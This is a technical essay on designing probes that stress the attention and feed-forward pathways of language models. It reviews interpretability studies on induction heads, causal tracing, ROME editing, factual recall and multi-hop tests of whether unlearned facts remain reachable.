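$$f_{\mathrm{ind}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\left\langle r_t,\, W_U[:,y_t]\right\rangle$$

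$M$ is the number of sequences, $r_t$ is what the head adds to the residual stream at position $t$, and $W_U[:,y_t]$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for the target token. A head scores highly only if it attends to a useful position and its output favours the target token. Chen and colleagues score previous-token heads by attention weights alone, because they define those heads entirely by which positions the heads attend to.

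The logit measure is also limited because it captures only a head's direct effect, so a head that passes useful information to a later layer can score close to zero. Reporting both measures is a reasonable default because a high attention score with a low logit contribution suggests that the head attends to the right token but doesn't itself turn it into an answer.

### Moving the cue: a test with ambiguous words

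Random strings make copying easy to isolate, but attention does much more than copy. Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how models use context to interpret ambiguous words in *Start Making Sense(s)*. For example, "lamb" means food in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". The token is the same in both sentences, so any difference between its vectors must come from the context.

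They measured a model's ability by how well the distance between the two vectors for "lamb" predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were, across 504 sentence pairs. The score is $R^2$, the share of variation in the ratings that the distances explain. Pythia-14M, the smallest model in the family, reached 0.15, and Pythia-410M reached 0.524, not far below the human level of 0.64.

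To find candidate heads, Rivière and Trott recorded how much attention each head paid from the ambiguous word to the cue ("marinated") at many points during training. They looked for heads whose attention to the cue rose as the model's $R^2$ rose. In Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3, which they label (3,1) and (3,2), stood out. By the end of training, Head (3,2) put an average weight of 0.76 on the cue.

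In all of these sentences, though, the cue comes directly before the ambiguous word. A head that always attends to the previous token would look just like a head that finds relevant context. Rivière and Trott therefore ran three control tasks:

- *Ordinary previous-token attention.* They subtracted each head's average attention to the previous token from its attention to the cue, to see whether the cue got anything extra.
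- *Position.* They inserted a nearly meaningless phrase between the cue and the word, as in "gaseous kind of atmosphere".
- *Part of speech.* They used a verb as the cue ("He polished the case") or a noun ("The promise was broken").

| Control task | Heads that passed in Pythia-14M | Heads that passed in Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token attention | (3,1) and (3,2), but only (3,2) at the end of training | 11 heads, including (1,14) and (6,5) |
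| Position | (3,1) | Several, including (1,7), (1,14), (6,4) and (24,8) |
| Part of speech | Neither | Several, including (1,7), (1,14), (4,7) and (6,10) |

Head (3,2) shows why one control wasn't enough. It paid more attention to the cue than to previous tokens in general, which looked like evidence of a specialised role. But when a phrase separated the cue from the noun, the head attended mostly to the last word of the phrase, usually "of". Head (3,1) followed the cue to its new position, but by the end of training it no longer passed the first test. Neither head in the small model therefore passed both tests at the end of training. In the larger model, Head (1,14) passed all three tests.

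The part-of-speech task changes the distance between the cue and the noun as well as the part of speech, because "the" separates them in "He polished the case". Distance alone could explain the failure of (3,2), which had already failed the position test. (3,1) had worked across a longer gap, so the change in grammar is the more likely cause of its failure. In Pythia-14M, verb cues and noun cues also drew attention from almost entirely separate sets of heads, mostly in layer 6.

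Rivière and Trott then disabled the candidate heads by setting their query and key matrices to zero. This removes a head's learned attention pattern but leaves its value and output matrices intact. In Pythia-14M, it lowered $R^2$ by about 0.03 more than disabling other heads in the same layer, a substantial drop given that the model's $R^2$ only reaches 0.15. In Pythia-410M, they disabled heads that had been the most consistent across the tests, including (1,14). The extra drop in $R^2$ averaged about 0.001 across layers, and they detected no extra drop in the layer where the model did best.

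The heads with the most general behaviour mattered least to performance. Rivière and Trott suggest redundancy as an explanation, since the larger model has 384 heads to the smaller one's 24, and several may do overlapping work. They also measured the effect of disabling heads on only the original sentences, where the cue is always adjacent. Heads that can find a distant cue might matter more when the cue is distant, but testing this would require human ratings for the modified sentences.

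### Stressing the pathway from inside the model

*Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and damages the attention pathway at random to test whether a confident answer depends on a few particular heads. This tests a prediction related to the one behind stress probes, that damaging attention should be informative about answers that come from the prompt in a way that it isn't for answers from memory. The method isn't a stress probe as defined earlier, because the inputs stay the same.

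The model first writes its answer normally. Kim and colleagues then run that answer through the model 40 more times. In each run, every head in one layer, about 60% of the way through the model, has a 15% chance of losing its output. The procedure doesn't change the attention weights in that layer, so the heads there still attend to the same tokens.

The 15% masking rate and the 40 runs come from a calculation. All four models in the study have 32 heads per layer, so with 40 runs the probability that some head in a layer is never masked is at most $32 \times 0.85^{40} \approx 0.05$. A higher masking rate would need fewer runs, but it would also remove more heads at once, and the model might fail for reasons unrelated to any particular pathway. At 15%, a run masks about five heads on average and rarely more than eight.

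Kim and colleagues measure how much the runs disagree at each token of the answer:

$$\mathrm{MI}_t = H(\bar p_t) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H\!\left(p_t^{(s)}\right)$$

where $p_t^{(s)}$ is the distribution over possible tokens in run $s$, $\bar p_t$ is the average of these distributions, $S$ is the number of runs and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Suppose half of the runs are certain of "garden" and half are certain of "bedroom". Each has zero entropy, but their average has an entropy of 0.69, so the score is 0.69. If instead every run gives each word a probability of one half, the average has the same entropy as the individual runs and the score is zero. The measure therefore picks out predictions that change when heads go missing, as opposed to predictions that were uncertain all along. The main version also discounts disagreement between similar tokens,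 such as "sleep" and "sleeping".

They tested this on four question-answering datasets. In CoQA, SQuAD and BabiQA, the prompt includes a passage that contains the answer. They used TriviaQA without its supporting documents, so the model had to answer from memory. For the results below, they took the half of Qwen3-4B's answers in which the model was most confident, then discarded either the most fragile half of those or the half with the highest entropy.

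| Dataset | Error rate among confident answers | After discarding the most fragile | After discarding the highest-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

On BabiQA and CoQA, fragility identified confident mistakes that entropy missed. For some of the BabiQA mistakes, most of the damaged runs repeated the wrong location, but a minority gave the right one. There was no comparable gain on SQuAD with this model. The method also failed on BabiQA with Llama-2-7B, where masking heads barely changed the output and right and wrong answers were equally stable. In a stress probe, such a result belongs in the "unscoreable" category because the stress had little effect on the behaviour.

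### Why fragility was high on TriviaQA but added nothing

Kim and colleagues' next experiment shows that recall uses these heads, so the TriviaQA result can't be explained by masking them having no effect. For each dataset, they took the 200 tokens with the highest disagreement scores and removed the heads that mattered most for each token. With the eight most important heads gone, the model's top prediction changed most often on TriviaQA, which tests recall from memory. It changed for 63% of these tokens there, compared with 43% on CoQA, 42% on BabiQA and 25% on SQuAD. Among the 200 tokens with the lowest scores, it changed for at most 1%.

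The proposed explanation is that MLP layers store facts and attention heads extract them. The heads do this whether the stored fact is strong, weak or wrong, so damaging the extraction disturbs good and bad answers alike. When the answer is in the passage, a mistake is more likely to come from attention itself, so an answer's fragility under this damage helps indicate whether it is wrong.

On TriviaQA, discarding fragile answers cut the error rate from 34.4% to 14.7%, and fragility ranked answers by correctness well above chance in all four models. Kim and colleagues' claim that the alignment between fragility and correctness is missing on this dataset is therefore too strong. But fragility added nothing to the model's ordinary confidence. After Kim and colleagues statistically removed what confidence and entropy already predicted, the remainder detected errors on TriviaQA no better than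 chance. On the other three datasets, the remainder was usually informative, but only slightly. Where there was a detectable effect, it would rank a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one between 54% and 60% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also tested the account on a single dataset by asking the SQuAD questions with and without the passage. Fragility ranked errors worse than simple confidence did, by 0.034 with the passage and 0.054 without it, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Only the second deficit was statistically significant, and they take this to reproduce the boundary between the two kinds of question. But the two figures are close and their confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the experiment is weak evidence that removing the passage widened the deficit. Removing it also made nearly all the answers wrong, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

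A more direct test would damage the MLP layer at the same depth by a similar amount. Kim and colleagues list this as a way to refute their hypothesis, because if it produced the same signal, the signal would not be specific to attention. Anyone using random damage as a stress needs this comparison, which serves the same purpose as matched controls for inputs.

### Distance, distractors and competing matches

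A designer can load the attention pathway through the prompt by adjusting three main settings, each of which also changes something else.

*Distance* is how far the information is from the place where the model needs it. Increasing it means adding filler, which can itself attract attention. When Rivière and Trott inserted "kind of" before the noun, several heads in Pythia-14M that had ignored the cue began attending to the last word of the phrase. They suggest that these heads respond to very common words such as "of". A fall in performance could therefore come from the filler's content, the longer prompt or the distance. A good control places the same filler before the target string, which keeps the prompt's length and words the same but the gap short. Using several kinds of filler helps with the content problem.

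*Distractors* are extra strings that don't match the target. They make the task harder even if the head never confuses them with it, because attention weights have to sum to one. Suppose the right position's match score, before the weights are normalised, is 5 higher than that of every other position. With $n$ other positions, its weight is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + n}$$

which is 0.94 for 10 other positions but only 0.13 for 1,000. A model could therefore fail at copying from a long prompt even though the right position was still the best match by a wide margin. Adding distractors tests how well a head concentrates its weight, and if the claim is about matching, the stress and control prompts should contain the same number of them.

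*Competing matches* test the matching itself. If the prompt contains "vq7 lom zet 4kd" and one decoy, "vq7 lom zet 9pb", a head that relies only on the preceding tokens should split its weight evenly between the two endings. With three decoys, the target should get a quarter of the weight. This gradual decline is a more specific prediction than a single drop. However, the decoys introduce three complications.

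The first is repetition. If all three decoys end in "9pb", that token gets three quarters of the weight, but it also appears three times in the prompt, and the repetition alone might make a model more likely to predict it. As with a single decoy, the control should include "9pb" equally often. Each decoy could instead have a different ending, but the errors would then be spread over several tokens.

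The second is the order of the target string and the decoys. The copy target in Chen and colleagues' measure is the token after the *latest* match, so a decoy that comes after the target string would count as the correct thing to copy. If a model's heads also favour recent matches, decoys will do more harm after the target than before it. Placing half the decoys before the target and half after, and reporting the two halves separately, shows how much of the drop depends on recency.

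The third is ambiguity. Once the prompt contains both strings, "vq7 lom zet" has two valid continuations, and only the instruction determines which one to give. An error might mean that the model failed to follow the instruction, not that its heads matched the wrong string. The control prompts offer a partial check because their strings all start differently. When the model produces the first token of its answer, it has no earlier part of the string to match, so it has to use the instruction to choose. If it often starts the wrong string on these prompts, it has trouble following the instruction even without decoys, and its errors with decoys are weaker evidence about matching.

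## Building probes for the feed-forward pathway

Factual recall, with prompts such as "Mongolia has the capital city of", is the obvious task for stressing the MLP layers. As explained earlier, recall also needs attention, so a probe designer has to know which steps of recall the MLP layers perform.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, developed the view, mentioned earlier, of MLP neurons as pattern detectors that each add a fixed vector. Without bias terms, an MLP layer computes

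$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the vector at one position, $k_i$ is a row of the first weight matrix (a *key*), $v_i$ is the matching row of the second (a *value*) and $f$ is the nonlinearity. The coefficient $f(x \cdot k_i)$ is how strongly the neuron fires.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three memories, $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and $x = (2, 1)$:

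| Key | Value | $x \cdot k_i$ | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 2) | 3 | 3 | (0, 6) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | (5, 5) | −2 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The output is (1, 6). The third memory has the largest value but adds nothing, because its key doesn't match. If $x$ changes to (1, 2), the second memory switches off too and the output becomes (0, 6). Llama models use a gated version, in which each coefficient is the product of two numbers that depend on $x$, but the output is still a weighted sum of values.

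The formula only rewrites the layer, so it can't be wrong. But the claim that the keys detect meaningful patterns and the values hold useful information about them is empirical. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) appropriately presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the layer.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues tested the claim on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. For example, a key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to text about TV shows. This is suggestive, but only one person judged each key, and the researchers didn't check whether people would also see patterns in randomly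 chosen passages.

The evidence about values is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-scoring token matched the next word of its key's strongest passage at most 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still rare. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 memories, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single memory. So a probe designer shouldn't expect one neuron to hold one fact. The patterns were also mostly phrases and topics, so concluding that the memories store facts about Mongolia requires a further inference.

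### How a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took that step with a method called *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. It uses three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the model usually fails.
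3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back a clean activation at one position and layer.

The effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject recovered up to 6.6 points, with the peak in the middle layers. Restoring attention outputs there recovered 1.6 points, though attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers take in a vector identifying the subject and add stored facts about it, and that later attention layers copy this information to the end of the prompt.

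Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, filled in the route. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, they blocked the last position from attending to the subject over a window of middle-to-upper layers, and the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation ("has the capital city of"), lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect came in earlier layers. Their standard account has three steps:

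1. Early MLP layers *enrich* the vector at the last subject token with information about the subject.
2. Attention carries the relation to the last position.
3. Attention heads in later layers use the relation to extract the wanted attribute from the subject's vector.

Geva and colleagues measured enrichment by applying the logit lens to the subject's vector and counting how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. The share rose to nearly half in the later layers, and interventions showed that the enrichment came mainly from early MLP layers. But this measures association more than knowledge. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

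They observed the third step in about 70% of predictions, which leaves about 30% unexplained. The attention heads that extracted an attribute often also encoded the link between subject and attribute in their weights. So even on the standard account, the MLP layers don't hold all of a model's factual knowledge.

The account may also need adjusting for other models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, restoring early attention outputs at the last subject token had a large effect in Qwen models, and the paper concludes that these models store facts partly in attention. But the effect could also come from assembling a name from several tokens, which is how *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) explained a similar early attention effect in GPT-J. Without attention, the vector at "Needle" contains no trace of "Space", so the MLP layers have no information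 about which needle is meant. Blocking attention there would damage recall even if every fact were in the MLP layers. Comparing single-token and multi-token subjects would help separate the two explanations.

### Editing a fact is weak evidence of where the model stores it

Meng and colleagues also tried to confirm their account by changing a fact. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix $W$ of one MLP layer as a memory in which a key $k_*$ for the subject retrieves a value $v_*$. Here a key is the pattern of coefficients across the whole layer, and not a single neuron's weights. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME finds a value that produces "Paris" and sets

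$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and the use of $C$ limits the disturbance to other memories. ROME changed the answer in 99.8% of cases on a standard benchmark. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer managed 99.6%, though, so this figure alone says little about storage.

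Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, raised a more serious objection. If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best in the layers that tracing identifies for that fact. They tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well ROME rewrote a fact, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. The tracing result alone explained 1.6%. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13).

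I don't think a ceiling effect of the kind described earlier is enough to explain the weak link between tracing and editing success. ROME may have left little variation to explain, since it scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left plenty unexplained, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

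A better reply, which Hase and colleagues largely make, is that tracing shows where information about the fact passes through the model, while editing shows where a change can override that information. Since each layer adds to a running total, a large enough addition at one layer could outweigh the contributions of several others.

Later work has cast more doubt on editing as evidence of location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied 16 attention heads (of 1,024) that a readout probe had linked to truthful answers. A simple edit to these heads made the model much more truthful than the same kind of edit to random heads did. But when they searched for the best possible edit at each location, 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also edited single heads, and five of the 24 they chose at random matched the result of fine-tuning the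 attention output weights throughout the model. None of those five had stood out in the readout probe. The experiment concerned truthfulness and attention heads, not facts and MLP layers, so it doesn't directly refute ROME's interpretation, but it shows that a successful edit can look like strong evidence of location when it isn't.

Causal tracing remains a reasonable way to choose which layers and positions to name in a stress probe's hypothesis, but a successful edit in those layers shouldn't count as confirming that hypothesis.

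### Choosing the facts and the prompts

A recall probe can put more load on the MLP layers by using questions about rarer subjects. Enrichment may be weaker for these subjects. If so, the model's accuracy should fall even when the demands on attention stay the same. The designer has to control at least four things.

*The model must know the facts.* Geva and colleagues (2023) and Hase and colleagues kept only facts that the model completed correctly. In a stress probe, some rare facts will pass this filter by luck and then fail on the next test, which looks like an effect of stress. It's safer to select facts with one set of phrasings and measure accuracy with another.

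*The subjects should vary in rarity without differing much in other ways.* Common and rare subjects should have the same number of tokens, because rare names often split into more tokens, which attention then has to combine. If the training data is public, researchers can measure rarity by counting how often each subject appears with its answer. Otherwise they need a rougher measure, such as page views for the subject's Wikipedia article.

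*The prompt must not give away the answer.* For *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built a set of 160 facts covering ten relations, which is a useful example to follow. They removed subjects that contain their own answer, such as the Leaning Tower of Pisa. They also avoided questions with two valid answers. "The Eiffel Tower is located in" could continue with "Paris" or "France", so their template specifies the city. Some hints remain, however. A model could guess that the broadcaster Bayrischer Rundfunk has its headquarters in Munich just from "Bayrischer", which means "Bavarian".

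*The syntax and the relation should stay the same.* Hakimi and colleagues used one template per relation and found that OLMo-7B learned some relations much later than others. It first reached 80% accuracy on facts about places after about 104 billion tokens of training, but needed about 293 billion for facts whose answer is a person's name. If the common facts in a probe set were mostly about places and the rare ones mostly about people, the effect of rarity would be mixed with the effect of question type.

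Facts about sport make a convenient example, because a famous player and an obscure one can share an answer:

| Condition | Prompt | Invented accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Famous, from memory | Roger Federer plays professionally in the sport of | 0.95 |
| Obscure, from memory | (a little-known tennis player) plays professionally in the sport of | 0.60 |
| Famous, answer supplied | the first prompt, after a sentence giving his sport | 0.99 |
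| Obscure, answer supplied | the second prompt, after a sentence giving the player's sport | 0.96 |

The last two conditions are the controls. The memory prompts should begin with an irrelevant sentence as long as the one that supplies the answer in the controls, so that prompts in all four conditions are equally long. Rarity lowers accuracy by 0.35 when the model answers from memory and by 0.03 when the prompt supplies the answer, so the excess drop is 0.32. If the model were only struggling to read unfamiliar names, accuracy should fall noticeably in both cases.

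### Swapping entities and relations

Another way to isolate recall is to swap either the subject or the relation and keep the rest of the sentence fixed. Changing the subject from "Mongolia" to "Peru" changes which facts the MLP layers have to supply, while changing the relation from "capital" to "official language" changes what attention has to extract. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) describes recall questions of this kind and compares them with reasoning questions that include puzzles from linguistics olympiads.

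Fartale and colleagues looked for layers, heads and neurons that were more active on one type of question, then disabled them:

| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components of equal size | −2% | −2% |

The measured loss of factual accuracy, 15% ± 3%, comes from one model. The abstract claims a consistent pattern across the Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families, but the experimental setup names Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the model for all the analysis, and the conclusion leaves LLaMA and Mistral to future work.

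The test was also small, with 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. Each question accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so a 2% change is less than one question and a 15% change is four and a half. The figures must be averages over several runs or subsets, relative changes, or scores other than a count of correct answers. In any case, the differences depend on only a few questions.

The sample questions are also poorly matched. The recall question asks for the capital of France. The reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. It is much longer, although the two types were meant to be equal in length, and a model could answer it by copying from the prompt. The difference between the two types might then partly reflect memory versus reading rather than memory versus reasoning.

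The results also don't fit the paper's summary very well. The summary links early and middle layers to recall and deep layers to reasoning, but the layers consistently linked to reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, and those linked to recall included 19 and 25. For a feed-forward probe, the larger limitation is that the intervention disabled layers, heads and neurons together. There were 239 heads consistently linked to recall, so the 15% can't be attributed to the MLP layers.

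### What attention contributes to recall

Attention heads help produce the recalled answer as well as move it. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes three types of head whose contributions add up. *Subject heads* attend to the subject and raise the logits of attributes associated with it, including irrelevant ones. *Relation heads* attend to the relation and raise the logits of many answers of the right kind, without favouring the correct one. *Mixed heads* do both. Suppose the prompt is "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of" and, using invented numbers, relation heads add 2 to the logits of "basketball", "tennis" and "football", while subject heads add 3 to "basketball" and "Lakers". "Basketball" gets the highest total, 5, though neither group would have picked it out alone.

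Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, traced these contributions with readout probes. They wanted to know which internal vectors would let a linear classifier identify the relation between two entities, such as "child" or "sport". They took their measurements just before the model produced the second entity. For each head, they computed what it adds to the residual stream at that position, which is the weighted sum given in the first section. To get MLP features, they passed each head's contribution into the MLP of the same layer, holding the normalisation and gate values fixed at those from the ordinary run. The classifier then had to choose among five relations after seeing five examples of each:

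| Features | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention contributions, by head | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 89.7% |
| The same, passed through the MLP | 90.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| Full MLP state | 85.8% | 86.4% | 85.9% | 80.4% |
| Full attention state | 83.7% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 75.1% |
| Attention from the first entity only | 59.6% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 59.6% |

Keeping the heads separate gives the clearest gain, probably because adding them together mixes signals that a linear classifier could otherwise use individually. The advantage of attention over the MLP version is tiny, and it reverses in all four models when the classifier chooses among ten relations. But with only one example per relation, the full attention state did far better than the separate heads (59% to 66%, against 38% to 43%, for five relations).

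The one-example result may come from how Popovič and Färber selected features. For each relation, they kept the 3,000 features that best ranked its examples above those of the other relations. With one example of each of five relations, a meaningless feature has a one-in-five chance of a perfect score. The smallest Llama model has about a million per-head features, so about 200,000 would get a perfect score by luck.

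These results don't show that attention matters more than the MLP layers in recall. The MLP features were attention contributions passed through an MLP at the final position, so they didn't include what the MLP layers write at the subject, where the standard account places enrichment. The classifier also had to identify the relation, which the prompt expresses, and not the missing fact. On the standard account, attention brings this information to the final position, so attention features would be expected to carry it. The poor scores for features from the first entity alone fit this, because a person's name doesn't determine which fact about them the text concerns.

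### Holding the extraction step constant

A recall probe therefore loads attention as well as the MLP layers, which fits the earlier finding that removing attention heads often changed answers on TriviaQA. A designer can't avoid this, but can try to keep the load on attention the same in the stress and control prompts.

A simple first step is to put the subject before the relation. In "The capital of Mongolia is", the model has already read "capital" when it reaches "Mongolia", so the vector there may contain information about the relation. In "Mongolia has the capital city of", the relation comes later, so the vector at "Mongolia" is the same whichever relation follows. If the model knows Mongolia's official language but not its capital, weak recognition of the name is then a poor explanation for the failure.

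The relation, template and number of tokens should also stay fixed while the subject changes, so that attention has to extract the same kind of attribute over the same distance. Questions that chain two facts require more than one extraction and are best left out of a first probe.

If the wrong answer is another sport, the relation heads raise the logits of both answers by similar amounts, so taking the logit difference mostly cancels their contribution. Using the same right and wrong answers for famous and obscure players also cancels any general preference for a common word such as "tennis". This doesn't work for capitals, because two countries rarely share one, but a researcher can pair Mongolia with Kazakhstan and use each country's capital as the wrong answer for the other. Averaging the two logit differences cancels any constant preference for either capital's name.

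These controls keep the extraction task the same, but the model may still use different attention heads for different subjects. In the final OLMo-7B model, Hakimi and colleagues counted 99 heads that contributed to the answers for particular facts but not to a relation as a whole. A direct check is to copy the middle-layer vectors at the last subject token from a prompt about a famous tennis player into the prompt about an obscure one. If the model now answers "tennis", its later attention layers can extract the answer when the subject's vector contains it, and the original failure probably arose earlier. The same swap from a famous basketball player should produce "basketball". If neither swap works, the probe has not isolated enrichment, and a drop in accuracy for obscure players could come from either pathway.

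## Testing whether edited or unlearned facts remain reachable

Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, such as private information about a person. A simple check is to ask the model directly about the removed facts. But if the model can reach a fact by more than one pathway, unlearning might disrupt only the usual one, and questions that use another pathway should still retrieve the fact. Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025) based a test on this hypothesis in *The Unlearning Mirage*. Their indirect questions retrieved many facts that direct questions missed, but the evidence that those facts survived on a different pathway is weak.

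In their running example, a developer wants a model to forget Stephen King:

| Type of question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | Who wrote *The Shining*? | Stephen King |
| Two-hop | Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance? | Stephen King |
| Three-hop | Who is married to the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance? | Tabitha King |
| Alias | Which author is known as the King of Horror? | Stephen King |

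A two-hop question requires combining two facts, such as that Jack Torrance is the protagonist of *The Shining* and that King wrote it. The question doesn't name the book, called the *bridge entity*, so the model has to identify it. An alias question replaces a name with another name for the same thing.

### Building the questions from the model's own answers

Shah and colleagues generate their questions from what the original model says before any unlearning:

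1. They ask the model about King, and a language model splits the answers into triples such as (Stephen King, wrote, *The Shining*).
2. They ask about the new entities in these triples, which adds facts such as the name of the book's protagonist. Each round adds only 80% as many entities as the one before, so the graph of linked facts stays manageable.
3. The original model rates how relevant each triple is to King, which removes generic entries such as "books". It also judges whether two names, such as "Stephen King" and "Stephen Edwin King", refer to the same person.
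4. Paths through the graph become single-hop, two-hop and three-hop questions, and they sample 100 of each type.
5. They keep only the questions that the original model answers correctly, so that a later failure reflects the unlearning and not ignorance.

Building a graph takes 228 to 1,942 model calls per entity, but the same graph can be used to test every unlearning method. The questions covered 78% of RWKU, a benchmark with 13,131 questions about 200 famous people. The approach works less well for specialised knowledge, because models often give inconsistent answers to open-ended questions about it.

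The last step resembles a stress probe's check on base accuracy, but Shah and colleagues seem not to have applied it strictly. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 98.6% on the single-hop questions but only 84.1% on the three-hop ones. A strict filter should leave it close to 100% on both.

### What twelve unlearning methods left behind

Three of the methods train the model on the facts to be forgotten. Gradient ascent makes the right answers less likely, DPO teaches the model to prefer "I don't know", and NPO trains the model to avoid the right answers while limiting how far it drifts. Shah and colleagues ran each of these alone and with each of two ways of protecting other knowledge, giving nine variants. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to memorise the facts, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. The logit-difference method trains an assistant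 model on the facts and subtracts its scores from the main model's. The in-context method leaves the weights unchanged and instructs the model to act as if it no longer knows about the person.

On RWKU, the models gave the supposedly forgotten answer this often (lower is better):

| Method | Single-hop | Two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 98.6% | 97.2% | 84.1% |
| Logit difference | 11.2% | 18.7% | 28.1% |
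| In-context instruction | 14.7% | 19.2% | 28.5% |
| NPO | 16.2% | 22.9% | 30.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 19.3% | 23.8% | 31.2% |
| DPO | 22.1% | 30.9% | 34.6% |
| Task vector | 28.3% | 44.5% | 54.1% |
| Average of all twelve | 20.1% | 27.0% | 33.9% |

The rate rose with each added hop for all twelve methods. The averages understate the effect, because the original model scored lower on three-hop questions. The unlearned models kept about 20% of the original model's score on single-hop questions, 28% on two-hop and 40% on three-hop.

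Shah and colleagues report results for aliases only on two-hop questions, where an alias replaced the name of an intermediate entity. This raised the average rate from 27.0% to 29.4%. They give no margins of error, and each figure averages three runs that each removed only two of the benchmark's 200 target people. The 2.4-point difference could easily depend on who those people were. The effect of extra hops is better supported, since it also appeared in two other models and on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors.

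### A second pathway is only one explanation

Suppose an unlearned model answered the Jack Torrance question by identifying *The Shining* and then retrieving its author just as it does for a direct question. It couldn't do better on such questions than on direct questions about the same books. It would probably do worse, because unlearning also damages neighbouring facts: on average, the models answered only 61.7% of the questions about facts one step away from the target, such as the name of the book's protagonist. Yet they did better on two-hop questions, so these must have some advantage over direct ones. It could be a separate pathway, but it could also be one of the following:

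- *Better-known facts.* A two-hop question about a book exists only if the model knows something else about the book, which favours famous ones. Shah and colleagues sampled each type of question separately, so the direct questions may concern more obscure facts.
- *Shortcuts.* "Jack Torrance" and "Stephen King" often occur in the same texts, so the model may link them directly without identifying the book. Unlearning would then have missed a separate single-hop fact.
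- *Wording.* The model may have learned to suppress its answer in response to particular phrases, such as the book's title. The same components would retrieve King for both questions, but only the direct one would trigger the suppression.

Two results in the study favour the last explanation over a separate pathway. The first comes from the in-context method. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that gradient updates disrupt only the dominant pathway, but this method makes no updates. Its rate still rose by 13.8 points from single-hop to three-hop questions, the same as the average for all twelve methods. An instruction to forget a person plausibly has less effect when the question doesn't obviously concern that person.

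The second comes from prompting the models to work through two-hop questions step by step. Once a model has written down *The Shining*, all that remains is nearly a direct question about its author, so if the pathway hypothesis is right, the rate should fall towards the single-hop figure of 20.1%. It only fell from 27.0% to 26.9%. This is only suggestive, because a model may name the author without first writing down the book.

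Researchers could deal with the first alternative by pairing each two-hop question with a direct question about the same book. Invented facts would help with the second, because researchers can write training data in which a character's name never appears next to the author's.

### What the Patchscopes analysis shows

Shah and colleagues looked for the pathways with *Patchscopes*, a method that copies a vector from one run of a model into a second prompt and has the model translate the vector into words. Their second prompt repeats a pattern ("cat is cat, table is table") and ends with a slot for the copied vector. If the model completes the pattern with "Stephen King", the vector presumably encoded him.

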